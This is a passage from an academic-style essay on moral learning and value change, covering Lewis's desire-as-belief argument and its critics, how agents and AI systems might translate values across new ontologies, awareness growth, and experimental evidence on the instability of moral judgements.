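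Let A be the proposition that Ben keeps a promise to a dead friend, and let G be the proposition that it would be good if he did. Ana is thinking about Ben, and V(A) is how much she wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, sets it out, the argument has these premises:

1. Desire as belief: V(A) = P(G). If Ana thinks it 70% likely that keeping the promise would be good, her desire has a strength of 0.7. This must hold whatever she has learned so far.
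2. Invariance: learning that A is true doesn't change how much Ana values A.
3. Bayesian updating: when Ana learns that A is true, her credence in G becomes P(G | A).

The first and third premises imply that Ana's desire has strength P(G | A) after she learns A. The second implies that its strength is still V(A), which was P(G). So P(G | A) = P(G), which means A and G must be independent.

They may be independent at first, but new evidence can easily change that. Suppose Ana gives each a probability of 1/2, and then a reliable friend tells her that at least one of them is true:

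| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps the promise, and that is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ben keeps it, and that isn't good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ben breaks it, and keeping it would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Ben breaks it, and keeping it wouldn't be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| Probability that keeping it is good | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| The same probability, given that Ben keeps it | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Ana's desire should now have a strength of 2/3. If she then learns that Ben kept the promise, desire as belief requires its strength to fall to 1/2, while invariance requires it to stay at 2/3. Lewis concluded that desire as belief had to be rejected, since the alternative was to give up Bayesian updating. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that the same kind of argument works against looser versions, in which the desire only has to be close to the credence or proportional to it.

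Lewis supported invariance by arguing that a full description of a case includes what is good as well as what happens, so the case's value can't depend on anyone's opinion about what is good. For example, in a case where pain is the only good thing and everybody is about to suffer, the suffering would be good. Someone who rejects that view of pain should just think the case very unlikely.

### Replies to Lewis

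*Defending desire-as-belief* (Price, 1989) replaces the first premise. According to Campbell, Price proposes that V(A) equals P(G | A), the probability that A is good given that it happens. The strength of Ana's desire then starts at 1/2 and stays there after the friend speaks and after she learns that Ben kept the promise. Lewis replied that this means wanting A to the extent that A makes it likely that something objectively good happens, and so forces all rational people to share the same ultimate desires. Campbell thinks this reply confuses the claim that there is one standard of goodness for everybody with the claim that each person has their own. Price's formula is compatible with both.

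Campbell's own objection is that Lewis was wrong to treat A and G as logically separate. Campbell argues that if desire as belief is true, the probability of G is really the conditional probability that something good happens given A, so learning A would never change it. This conflicts with an earlier result of Lewis's, that no systematic rule can turn conditional probabilities into the probabilities of ordinary propositions. Campbell replies that the earlier result is controversial.

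Hájek and Pettit let the meaning of "good" depend on the person's current beliefs and values. When Ana hears from the friend, the sentence "keeping the promise is good" then expresses a different proposition, whose probability can match her desire. Lewis had considered this move and thought it too easy, because some proposition will nearly always have the right probability.

Hájek and Pettit answer that some serious moral theories make goodness or rightness depend on the agent in this way. For instance, the right act may be the one that does the most expected good by the agent's own estimates. This may rescue desire as belief, but it doesn't suit a model of moral learning, because if "animals matter" changes meaning each time the diner's beliefs change, the diner's earlier and later credences aren't about the same question.

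*Desire-as-belief revisited* (Bradley and List, 2009) comes closest to the 2013 model. It describes each possible world as a pair of states, one covering all the ordinary facts and the other covering all the evaluative facts, such as what is good. If the two states are independent, evidence about ordinary facts never changes beliefs about what is good, and desire as belief is consistent with invariance. The friend's message to Ana isn't evidence of this kind, because it mixes ordinary and evaluative facts. If the two states are correlated, Bradley and List see no reason to accept invariance, since learning what happened can then give people evidence about whether it was good.

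A moral learner can't use the first half of this reply, because a moral prior is meant to connect ordinary observations with moral hypotheses. The diner who learned from the argument gave a probability of 0.12 to "animals matter and the argument convinces me". Independence would have required 0.36 × 0.20 = 0.072, the figure in the other diner's table, and that diner learned nothing. So someone who wants moral evidence has to accept the correlation and give up either invariance or the simple form of desire as belief.

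Bradley and Stefánsson reject invariance for another reason in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* (2016). Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the desirability of a proposition measures how welcome the news of it would be. Someone who is almost sure of surviving the day would hardly be excited to hear that they will. As a proposition becomes certain, its desirability approaches that of no news at all, so it can't stay the same, as invariance requires. The ranking of fully described worlds doesn't have to change, because only the desirability values shift.

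They also reject the simple form of desire as belief. Suppose two good friends fall overboard. You are nearly certain that saving the first would be good, and nearly certain that saving both would be good. But you want both saved about twice as much as you want one saved, and no probability can be twice a number close to 1. So desires have to reflect how good something would be as well as how likely it is to be good.

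### Does the extended outcome space escape?

The 2013 model does allow for degrees of goodness. When the diner thought it 20% likely that animals matter, the salad scored 0.6, which is 0.2 times the scale factor of 3. The model therefore resembles what Broome (1991) calls desire as expectation, the view that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome argues that this view is consistent with decision theory and that both followers and opponents of Hume should accept it.

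To see what happens to Lewis's contradiction, suppose that Ben has to decide. Keeping the promise has a utility of 1 if it is good and 0 if it isn't, and he has another option that is worth 0.6 either way. The friend tells him that he will keep the promise, or that keeping it is good, or both. Ben can now calculate in two ways:

- He can use his current credence that keeping the promise is good, which is 2/3. Keeping it scores 0.67, so he keeps it. His estimate of its value then drops to 1/2 when he sees that he has done so, which violates invariance.
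- He can use his credence given that he keeps the promise, which is 1/2. Keeping it scores 0.5, so he takes the other option. This respects invariance but violates the simple form of desire as belief, because the strength of his desire is 0.5 while his credence is 2/3.

Each calculation is internally consistent, so Lewis's argument doesn't refute the model. The model assigns a fixed utility to each combination of moral hypothesis and outcome, as Lewis's point about fully described cases requires, but it has no rule that an option's value must both always equal an unconditional credence and stay the same when the option comes true.

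Ben has to choose between the calculations, and *Utility Quilting* doesn't cover his case. It allows moral hypotheses to be correlated with ordinary facts, but only if the person's own actions can't affect their uncertainty about morality. The friend's message breaks that condition, because Ben could become certain that keeping the promise would have been good just by breaking it. The two calculations agree in ordinary cases such as ordering a salad, where the choice of meal gives the diner no evidence about animals. They differ when people treat their own behaviour as moral evidence, for example by reasoning that they wouldn't eat meat if it were wrong.

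Causal decision theory uses the first calculation, which evaluates an act by what it would cause and ignores what it would merely indicate. *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* argues that some versions of this theory avoid Lewis's result. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, replies that Lewis's arguments apply again on certain assumptions, and that the one formulation that blocks them is open to other objections.

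Desire as expectation also faces a newer argument. *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* (2015) proves that this view and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. Bradley and Stefánsson maintain that the view is consistent with Bayesian decision theory, but only if the contents of propositions about value aren't fixed. That is easier to accept for "this meal is good to degree 0.6", where the number depends on a choice of zero point, than for "animals matter". The diner can learn whether "animals matter" is true only if it means the same thing before and after the argument.

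## When a new concept changes what there is to value

The diner who heard the argument about meat moved probability from one existing hypothesis to another. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among possibilities a person has already thought of, but moral reflection sometimes adds a new possibility, or removes something the person's values were about.

Suppose a doctor in the 1850s ranks treatments by how well patients recover and how much pain they suffer, and then learns about informed consent. "The patient recovers after surgery" used to be one outcome but is now two, depending on whether the patient agreed to the operation. Conversely, someone may want their grandmother's ghost to be at peace, and later stop believing in ghosts. The extended outcome space of the 2013 model cannot represent either change, because its hypotheses and outcomes are fixed in advance.

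Treating the new idea as having had zero probability all along doesn't help, because Bayes' rule would then keep it at zero forever. It also misdescribes the person. Schipper (2025) points out in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism* that someone who gives an event zero probability would willingly bet everything they own against it, whereas someone who has never thought of the event wouldn't bet on either side.

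### An egoist and a utilitarian

An egoist cares only about their own pleasure, while a hedonistic utilitarian cares equally about everyone's. If both read Derek Parfit and come to agree that personal identity is a matter of degree, the utilitarian's values hardly change, because pleasure counts the same whoever feels it. But the egoist valued the pleasure of "my future self", and no longer believes that this phrase refers to exactly one person.

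A reasonable egoist might now care about people in proportion to how far they are continuous with the egoist. Imagine that surgeons could move half of the egoist's brain into another body, and that the resulting person would be the egoist to degree 0.5. The egoist used to regard that person as a stranger and gave their pleasure a weight of 0. Now the weight is 0.5. The utilitarian's weight is 1, so their values have moved closer together. (The egoist might go further and give everyone the same weight because that rule is simpler, but a drive to simplify is a separate influence on values.)

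The same change can also make them diverge. If the egoist at eighty is the same person as the present egoist only to degree 0.6, the egoist's concern for their own old age falls from 1 to 0.6, while the utilitarian's stays at 1.

People who start with almost identical values can also come to differ. Suppose two people make sacrifices to avoid coercing others, and then both come to see themselves as made up of parts that want different things. One decides that it is coercion when their conscience uses guilt to pressure the other parts, and does this less. The other decides that only coercion between people counts. Neither seems unreasonable. It would be unreasonable to give up the old concept and keep acting as if nothing had changed, but there is still more than one reasonable way to translate the old value into the new concept.

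### De Blanc's method

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) tries to calculate how to translate an agent's goal from its old model of the world into a new one. An agent has an ontological crisis when its goal has no clear meaning in the new model. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and then adopt quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings would avoid this problem because they don't depend on its model, but the agent would then care about the thermometer's reading and not the room's temperature.

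In de Blanc's version, each ontology is a model with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world may change state, and the agent makes an observation. The matrix Tˣ contains the probabilities of moving between states after action x, and A contains the probability of each observation in each state. Subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models, which have the same possible actions and observations.

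The method has three steps:

1. Define a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and a map φ⁻¹ that takes each old state to a distribution over new ones. (Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not exactly undo φ.)
2. Choose both maps together so that each model can simulate the other. If we translate a new state into old ones, apply an action in the old model and translate the result back, we should get what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and translation should leave the predicted observations unchanged.
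3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities.

In symbols, the second step minimises this quantity, where the sums run over the actions:

Σ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over the states. It measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another and is zero when they match.

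De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them bit by bit. Different runs ended at different solutions, and the best of ten gave this translation:

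| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about 50% each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should stand at the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect. The last column applies the same map to a different goal. An agent that wanted to stand on the second square would now value the middle square half as much, although it never had a view about partial success. The 0.5 comes from the geometry of the two corridors.

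The method has a more serious problem with moral questions. De Blanc requires the maps to depend only on the structure of the models, not on the names of the states. Suppose a diner thinks that no observation bears on whether animals matter. In this diner's model, "animals matter" and "animals don't matter" lead to the same observations and respond to actions in the same way, so a map that swaps the two scores as well as one that keeps them in place. After a trivial change of ontology, the diner could end up wanting the burger if animals matter and the salad if they don't.

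The averaging in the third step also means that no new state can be better than the best old one or worse than the worst. A child who thinks stealing is the worst wrong and then learns what torture is would have to rate torture no worse than stealing. And because every new state has to map to some mixture of old ones, the method can't represent the conclusion that something doesn't exist. A person who stops believing in ghosts would have to treat each ghostless world as some mixture of worlds with contented and restless ghosts.

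De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, notes that it is too slow for large models, and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values. In Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designer instead writes the goal as a description, and the agent looks for a variable in its learned model that fits. For instance, the utility might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The description amounts to a prior assumption about the world, since it may fit nothing in the model. This is a limitation, but the failure to find a match would at least be apparent.

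### The pointers problem

A machine that learns someone's values has to translate between two minds, rather than between two stages of one mind. *The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values are functions of latent variables, which people infer but don't directly observe. For example, people infer trees from light and happiness from a smile. They care about the actual values of these variables, not just their own estimates. Someone may want a friend who disappeared ten years ago to have lived happily, even if they will never find out.

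The variables a person cares about belong to that person's model of the world and may not correspond to anything real. Suppose an AI wants to help someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses the person's model, but its own, better model doesn't contain ghosts.

Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid this problem. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds. Mass graves appear mainly in pictures of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that the person wants genocides kept out of the news. To explain the mistake, we have to distinguish the person's estimate of how good a world is from how good it is by their values, which assumes we already know what their variables refer to.

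Watching what people do won't reveal everything they value either, because someone may care about the happiness of strangers whom none of their choices will ever affect.

Many concepts do refer to something, though. Looking at one tree tells you about other trees, and even an alien with very different concepts could make better predictions by noticing that pattern. *Natural Latents* (2025) formalizes this idea in a theorem about two agents who make the same predictions using different latent variables. It gives conditions that guarantee one agent's variable is a function of the other's, and proves that no weaker conditions would guarantee this without further assumptions. Roughly, the variable must explain everything that different parts of the observations have in common, and you must be able to infer it from any one part alone. The species of a tree comes close to meeting these conditions,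 since you can usually identify it from either the leaves or the bark.

Whether animals matter does not meet these conditions. The two diners who disagreed about the persuasive power of arguments made identical predictions, but one's moral variable depended on the argument and the other's didn't. So the theorem might help us translate "pain" or "promise" into a new ontology, but it is much less likely to help with "wrong".

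### Inferring new values from old ones

Even without a crisis, people face outcomes they have never ranked. An AI sees how a person acts in a limited number of situations and has to predict how they would value everything else, including new technologies and unprecedented disasters. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls this the value generalisation problem. Statistics about other people are enough to recommend music, but none exist for an outcome that has never happened.

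De Font-Reaulx's solution is that most values serve other values. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because the cousin presumably values being healthy. The value of an outcome o is therefore

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

Here r(o) is the value of o in itself, and the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects. Impact is the difference o makes to the expected value of x.

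In his example, Miriam values a flu vaccination only because it protects her from flu. Suppose she assigns a value of −10 to having flu and 0 to not having it, and thinks the vaccine will cut her risk from 40% to 10%. Her expected value is −1 with the vaccine and −4 without it, so the vaccine is worth 3 to her. If she were already immune, it would be worth nothing. A plain utility function could record that she values both the vaccine and avoiding flu, but not that she values the vaccine because it helps her avoid flu.

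This works for new things that matter because of their effects. If the doctor came to care about consent only because willing patients recover faster, the formula would give consent a value. But if consent matters in itself, its value is r(consent), which the formula needs as an input and can't calculate. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do when an instrumental value rests on a false belief, such as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless.

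### Keeping old probabilities in proportion

Economists and philosophers have made more progress on how new ideas change beliefs than on how they change values. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that when people become aware of new possibilities, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. For example, if Columbus had planned for reaching India, turning back or sinking, then becoming aware that he might find a continent he had never conceived of should not change how likely he thought sinking was relative to turning back.

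Suppose someone thinks it 20% likely that all animals matter and 80% likely that none do. Then it occurs to them that perhaps only some animals matter, and they give this a probability of 25%. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other two probabilities fall to 15% and 60%, keeping their ratio at 1 to 4. The method gets its name because it runs Bayesian updating backwards. If they later ruled out the new possibility, Bayes' rule would bring them back to 20% and 80%.

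The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new possibility should get. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the prior either. To handle removed concepts, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the model so that a discovery can also rule out some of the old possibilities.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that rational people can break the rule that becoming aware of a new possibility shouldn't change how likely the old ones seem relative to each other. Suppose your partner says they have to work late, but you then see them enter your best friend's house and become convinced that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that the two may be planning your surprise party, which hadn't crossed your mind. An affair should now seem less likely relative to their being warm friends,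 even though you were already aware of both possibilities.

The rule can fail even when the new idea only splits up old possibilities. In another of their examples, you are wondering whether tonight's foreign film is a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that its language could be easy or difficult. The cinema's owner is simple-minded, so the language is probably easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. Suppose you first thought a thriller was 50% likely. If you now think the language is 80% likely to be easy, and that a thriller is 70% likely if it is and 40% likely if it isn't, your probability of a thriller should rise to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%.

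A defender of the rule could say that you first become aware of the new distinction, keeping the old ratios, and then learn something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing happens between the two steps to justify the second. They accept the rule only where the new idea is irrelevant to the comparison between the old possibilities, and new moral concepts are often relevant to it. For example, someone who considers for the first time that sentience might come in degrees may find "animals matter" more plausible, because they no longer think it would commit them to treating mosquitoes like pigs.

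Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, gives a pair of cases that no rule based purely on structure could get right:

- You are staying in a flat with Bob, who is a tenant, and his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think each equally likely to be the singer. Then it occurs to you that there may be another tenant. It now seems more likely than before that the singer is a tenant.
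- Someone is about to toss a fair coin. You think that the tails side always shows a lion, and then learn that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. The chance of tails should stay at 50%.

In both cases, one of two equally likely possibilities turns out to have a second version. The right answers differ because you know how coins work. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that animals matter because they feel pain, and 50% likely that they don't matter. Then they realise that animals might matter because they have lives of their own. Nobody knows enough about how moral facts work to say whether "animals matter" should become more likely, as with the tenants, or stay at 50%, as with the coin.

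Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that people must revise their picture of what is possible before a rule for beliefs can be stated. Schipper suggests that a transformative idea may make people abandon their old probabilities. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in one set of probabilities and 40% in another, and acts on the one they trust more. A new idea can be fitted into the first set in three equally plausible ways, but into the second in only one. Each version of the first set now has 20% and the second set still has 40%, so the person switches to the second. They now act on different probabilities, even though the ratios within each set have not changed.

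### Would a similar rule work for values?

The matching rule for values would keep the ratios of utility differences among old outcomes fixed, since only those ratios are meaningful. If the change in utility from Amsterdam to Bangkok was three times the change from Bangkok to Cardiff, it should still be three times as large after the traveller hears about Dakar.

Karni and Vierø already assume this. One of their axioms requires people to rank gambles between familiar outcomes as they did before, so the new utility function agrees with the old one wherever both apply. Their theorem about beliefs depends on a rule for values, so it can't support one. Schipper reports that his earlier experiment with Ma failed to reject the assumption, but that experiment only added outcomes to lotteries and involved no transformative ideas.

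The doctor example shows how the rule can fail. Suppose the doctor originally valued recovery through surgery at 10, partial recovery with medicine at 7 and no treatment at 0. After learning the concept of consent, the doctor still values surgery at 10 if the patient agreed to it, but only at 2 if not, and realises that 60% of patients never agreed. Surgery is now worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2 = 5.2. Patients who take the medicine do so willingly, so medicine stays at 7 and the doctor now ranks it above surgery.

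Even if the rule covers only fully described outcomes, as a defender could say, the doctor had no way of knowing that "recovery through surgery" wasn't one. Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, explains why such reversals are normal. People often prefer one outcome to another because of its properties. Someone who wants a pear because it is sweet, for example, may not want a sweet pear that is discoloured. A person who becomes aware of a new property can therefore have good reason to reorder things they had already ranked.

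The rule is more plausible when the new outcome is a separate alternative, like Dakar. In an earlier book, which Mahtani quotes, Bradley asks people in such cases to "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences". The rule still has exceptions. For example, someone who learns that meat can be grown without killing animals may think worse of the ordinary burger, because killing no longer seems necessary for eating meat.

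Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, offer a different kind of rule, for people who expect their awareness to grow. They discuss the philosopher L. A. Paul's example of someone deciding whether to become a parent, who can't yet imagine what it will be like. In the simplest case, the person should value an outcome o now at the average of the values they might give it later:

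v(o) = Σ P(vᵢ⁺) × vᵢ⁺(o)

Each vᵢ⁺ is a set of values the person might have after becoming more aware but not changing in any other way. If they see a 70% chance that they would value parenthood at 8 and a 30% chance that they would value it at −5, they should value it at 4.1 now. They can base these probabilities on similar past decisions, or on people like themselves who already have children.

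This is the most defensible of these rules, because it doesn't require the person to keep their old values. It does require the present and future value functions to share a unit and a zero point, so the person again needs scale factors, this time between their possible future selves. They also have to judge which of those selves would be more enlightened and which merely different. The rule helps only before the change. A doctor who has just learned about consent has to decide how much it matters, and can't settle that by predicting their own decision.

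Another drawback of a rule that preserves old preferences is that it also preserves any conflicts among them. Under this rule, the official who ranked three drug plans in a circle would have to keep that circular ranking after learning of a fourth plan.

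## How inconsistent people's moral judgements are

The official who ranked three drug plans in a circle is a made-up example, but real people also give conflicting answers to moral questions. They do so for different reasons, and the reason matters for a model of moral learning. Random slips average out if someone answers often enough. Changes of mind are what the model is meant to describe. If a person's answer depends on how the question is worded, there may be no single preference to put into the model. If two of their values conflict, asking more carefully won't remove the inconsistency.

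### Cycles in individual choice

The best-known experiment on cycles, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969), used five gambles that ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning $5.00 (a) to an 11/24 chance of winning $4.00 (e). Cards showed the prizes as numbers but the chances only as sectors of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to choose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing a with e.

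Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test. The eight who showed this pattern went on to the main experiment, in which they chose between every pair of gambles 20 times over five weeks. One of them chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Six of the eight produced cycles like this.

The second experiment is closer to a moral question. Students chose which of two applicants a college should admit, knowing that intellectual ability mattered most but that the scores weren't perfectly reliable. In one set, the five applicants scored 66, 72, 78, 84 and 90 for intellect, and those with higher intellect scored lower on emotional stability and social skills. Someone who ignores small gaps in intellect will prefer each applicant to the one who scored 6 points higher, because of the other two scores, but will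 prefer the applicant who scored 90 to the one who scored 66. Of 36 students, 15 passed a similar preliminary test, and in the main session 31% of their choices among three applicants formed cycles, compared with about 20% expected from students with transitive preferences who sometimes varied their answers.

These cycles weren't just slips. One student, shown the cycles in his own choices, at first said he must have made a mistake, but he called the rule that would produce them a reasonable way to choose once Tversky explained it. However, Tversky picked participants who were likely to produce cycles, and he wanted to show only that cycles can happen, not to measure how common they are.

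### Cycles or changing moods?

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) argue in *Transitivity of Preferences* that even this evidence is weaker than it looks. Tversky counted someone as preferring a to b if they chose a more than half the time, but a person's choices can form a cycle by that measure even if they never hold a circular ranking.

Suppose the official thinks only about lives on a third of days, only about fairness on another third, and only about promises on the rest. The official then ranks the drug plans A, B, C on the first kind of day; B, C, A on the second; and C, A, B on the third. Over a year, the official chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although the ranking on each day is transitive.

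Regenwetter and colleagues therefore use a different test. If a person always has some transitive ranking, which may vary, their choices must satisfy this inequality for any three options:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

For the official, the left side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is allowed. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. If they do so only 70% of the time, the left side is 1.1, which is over the limit of 1, so varying moods can't explain their choices.

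When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's eight gamblers, six had made choices that broke the inequality, but only one broke it by a statistically significant amount. They then repeated the experiment with 18 undergraduates they hadn't selected in advance, using three sets of gambles. Only one participant broke the inequality significantly, in two of the three sets. Two significant results out of 54 is no more than chance would produce. The test was able to detect violations, since it caught 77% of 1,000 simulated ones.

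However, passing the test doesn't prove that someone's rankings are transitive. A person who ranked A over B, B over C and C over A half the time, and the reverse the other half, would choose each option in a pair 50% of the time and pass easily. The method also assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts this assumption with a second approach.

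Other researchers have found stronger evidence of cycles. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, based their lotteries on a paradox in which each of three lotteries can be more likely than not to beat the next, with the third beating the first. Cycles could be the most common pattern even after they considered transitive explanations. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found that many individuals predictably had cycles by Tversky's majority measure, though varying moods can also produce cycles by that measure.

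It seems likely that some people really do have cyclic preferences when the options tend to produce them, but that most people's choices between gambles fit a mixture of transitive rankings. This is encouraging for the 2013 model, which also divides a person's views among several consistent rankings. But the model requires the probability that each ranking is correct, which is not the same as how often the person has that ranking in mind. For example, the official may think about promises only on days when a colleague mentions them.

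### Order and wording

Moral judgements also depend on what a person has just read. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one scenario, Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack, where it kills one. In another, Push, someone stops the boxcar by pushing a hiker in front of it. In a third, Drop, they use a trapdoor instead of pushing the hiker. Each participant rated Switch and one of the other two, from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

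Switch's average rating was 3.2, on the good side of the midpoint, when it came first, and 4.2, on the bad side, when it came second. The order also affected whether people saw a moral difference between the cases. When Switch came first, 24% gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% when Push came first.

Philosophers showed about the same effects as everyone else, including those who specialised in ethics, said they were experts on these cases, or said they already had a stable opinion. Half the participants had to wait 15 seconds before each answer and consider other versions of the case, but this didn't reduce the effects.

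Some of this order effect could in principle be learning. A person who has just read Push might notice an objection to diverting the boxcar that they had overlooked. But the 77% of the philosophers who already knew about such cases were just as sensitive to the order.

Judgements about general principles are a cleaner test of order effects, because participants made them after reading all the cases. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule should reach the same view whatever order the evidence comes in. The doctrine of double effect, one such principle, holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing them as a side effect. In a 2012 study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% of philosophers accepted it after reading the cases in one order and 46% after reading them in the other. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, no real difference. The effect of order on judgements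 about cases is well supported, but its effect on judgements about principles is uncertain.

The same participants also answered versions of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the first version they read described deaths, and 32% when it described lives saved. For the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. The two groups of philosophers should have differed only in the wording they read first, so at least 47% of philosophers (79 minus 32) would have answered the two versions differently, assuming each had a definite answer to both.

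The true share could be higher. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that comparisons between groups can't accurately measure the extent of framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect by giving the same people the different versions of each.

The psychologist David Mandel has suggested that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make it reasonable to respond to the wording. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on the problem showed the same effect, even though they presumably know the numbers are exact. Participants also answered a second story with the opposite wording, and their answers shifted towards those people usually gave to the first wording. Mandel's explanation doesn't predict this, because reading the first story didn't change what the words in the second meant.

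People's moral judgements also depend on how researchers ask for them. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy, Lemli and colleagues reported six studies, with 719 participants in total, showing that people's moral ranking of two actions can reverse depending on how they evaluate the actions and what kind of answer they give. None of these effects is random error. A model trained on answers to one version of a question would learn something about how people respond to that version, but it could be wrong about how the same people respond to another.

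### Asking the same question again

People don't always repeat their answers, even when the wording stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The analysis covered 19 participants in a first study and 52 in a second.

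In one of the harder questions, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants were almost evenly split, with 53% of all answers favouring A. On average, each participant gave their own more common answer 86% of the time, whereas someone who answered by tossing a coin 20 times would average about 59%. On three easy questions, where nearly everyone agreed, the figure was above 99%. Only 5 of the 52 participants answered every repeated question the same way each time.

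Haste doesn't seem to be the cause, since people took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice. A better explanation is that the patients seemed about equally deserving. To measure this, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each participant's choices, in which the chance of choosing one patient depends only on the difference between the two patients' scores:

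log (P(A) / P(B)) = score of A − score of B

A score is a weighted sum of the patient's features. Suppose someone gives 0.1 points for each year of life gained and 0.6 for each dependent. A patient who would gain 20 years and has no dependents scores 2.0, and one who would gain 10 years and has two dependents scores 2.2. The model predicts that this person will choose the second patient 55% of the time. If the scores differed by 2 points, it would predict that they choose the higher-scoring patient 88% of the time. As the model predicts, participants' choices were less stable when their own scores for the two patients were close.

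The 2013 model can accommodate near-ties, because one utility function can represent someone who is nearly indifferent and answers at random. But a second analysis suggests that near-ties don't explain all of the inconsistency. Boerstler and colleagues trained a separate statistical model on each session, then compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed 80% of the time on average, compared with 73% for models of two different people and 89% for models trained on a simulated participant who followed a fixed rule.

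Boerstler and colleagues take the gap between 80% and 89% as evidence that people changed how they made decisions from session to session. But the simulated participant made no mistakes. A person with fixed weights who answered close questions at random would also score below 89%, so the gap doesn't measure how much the weights changed.

These shifts could also be changes of mind. Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong studied this by asking 288 people to judge dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, then to judge them again about a week later. Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% switched their answer on whether someone should make the sacrifice. In Imperfect Cognitions' *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), they report finding no evidence for any of the three explanations they considered. One was that such dilemmas are unusually hard, but judgements about them were about as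 stable as answers to other moral questionnaires. Rehren (2020) reports in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* that changing one's mind for reasons couldn't easily account for the shifts either. Treating every shift in a model as a response to moral evidence would therefore imply evidence where there probably was none.

### Learning from unstable answers

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, used simulated people to test how much such problems affect a machine that tries to learn someone's moral preferences. They compared active learning, in which a program uses the answers so far to choose the most informative next question, with asking questions at random. Most of the simulated people scored each option by a weighted sum of its features, and each person answered up to 50 questions. The researchers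 then checked how well each method predicted the person's answers to 1,000 new questions.

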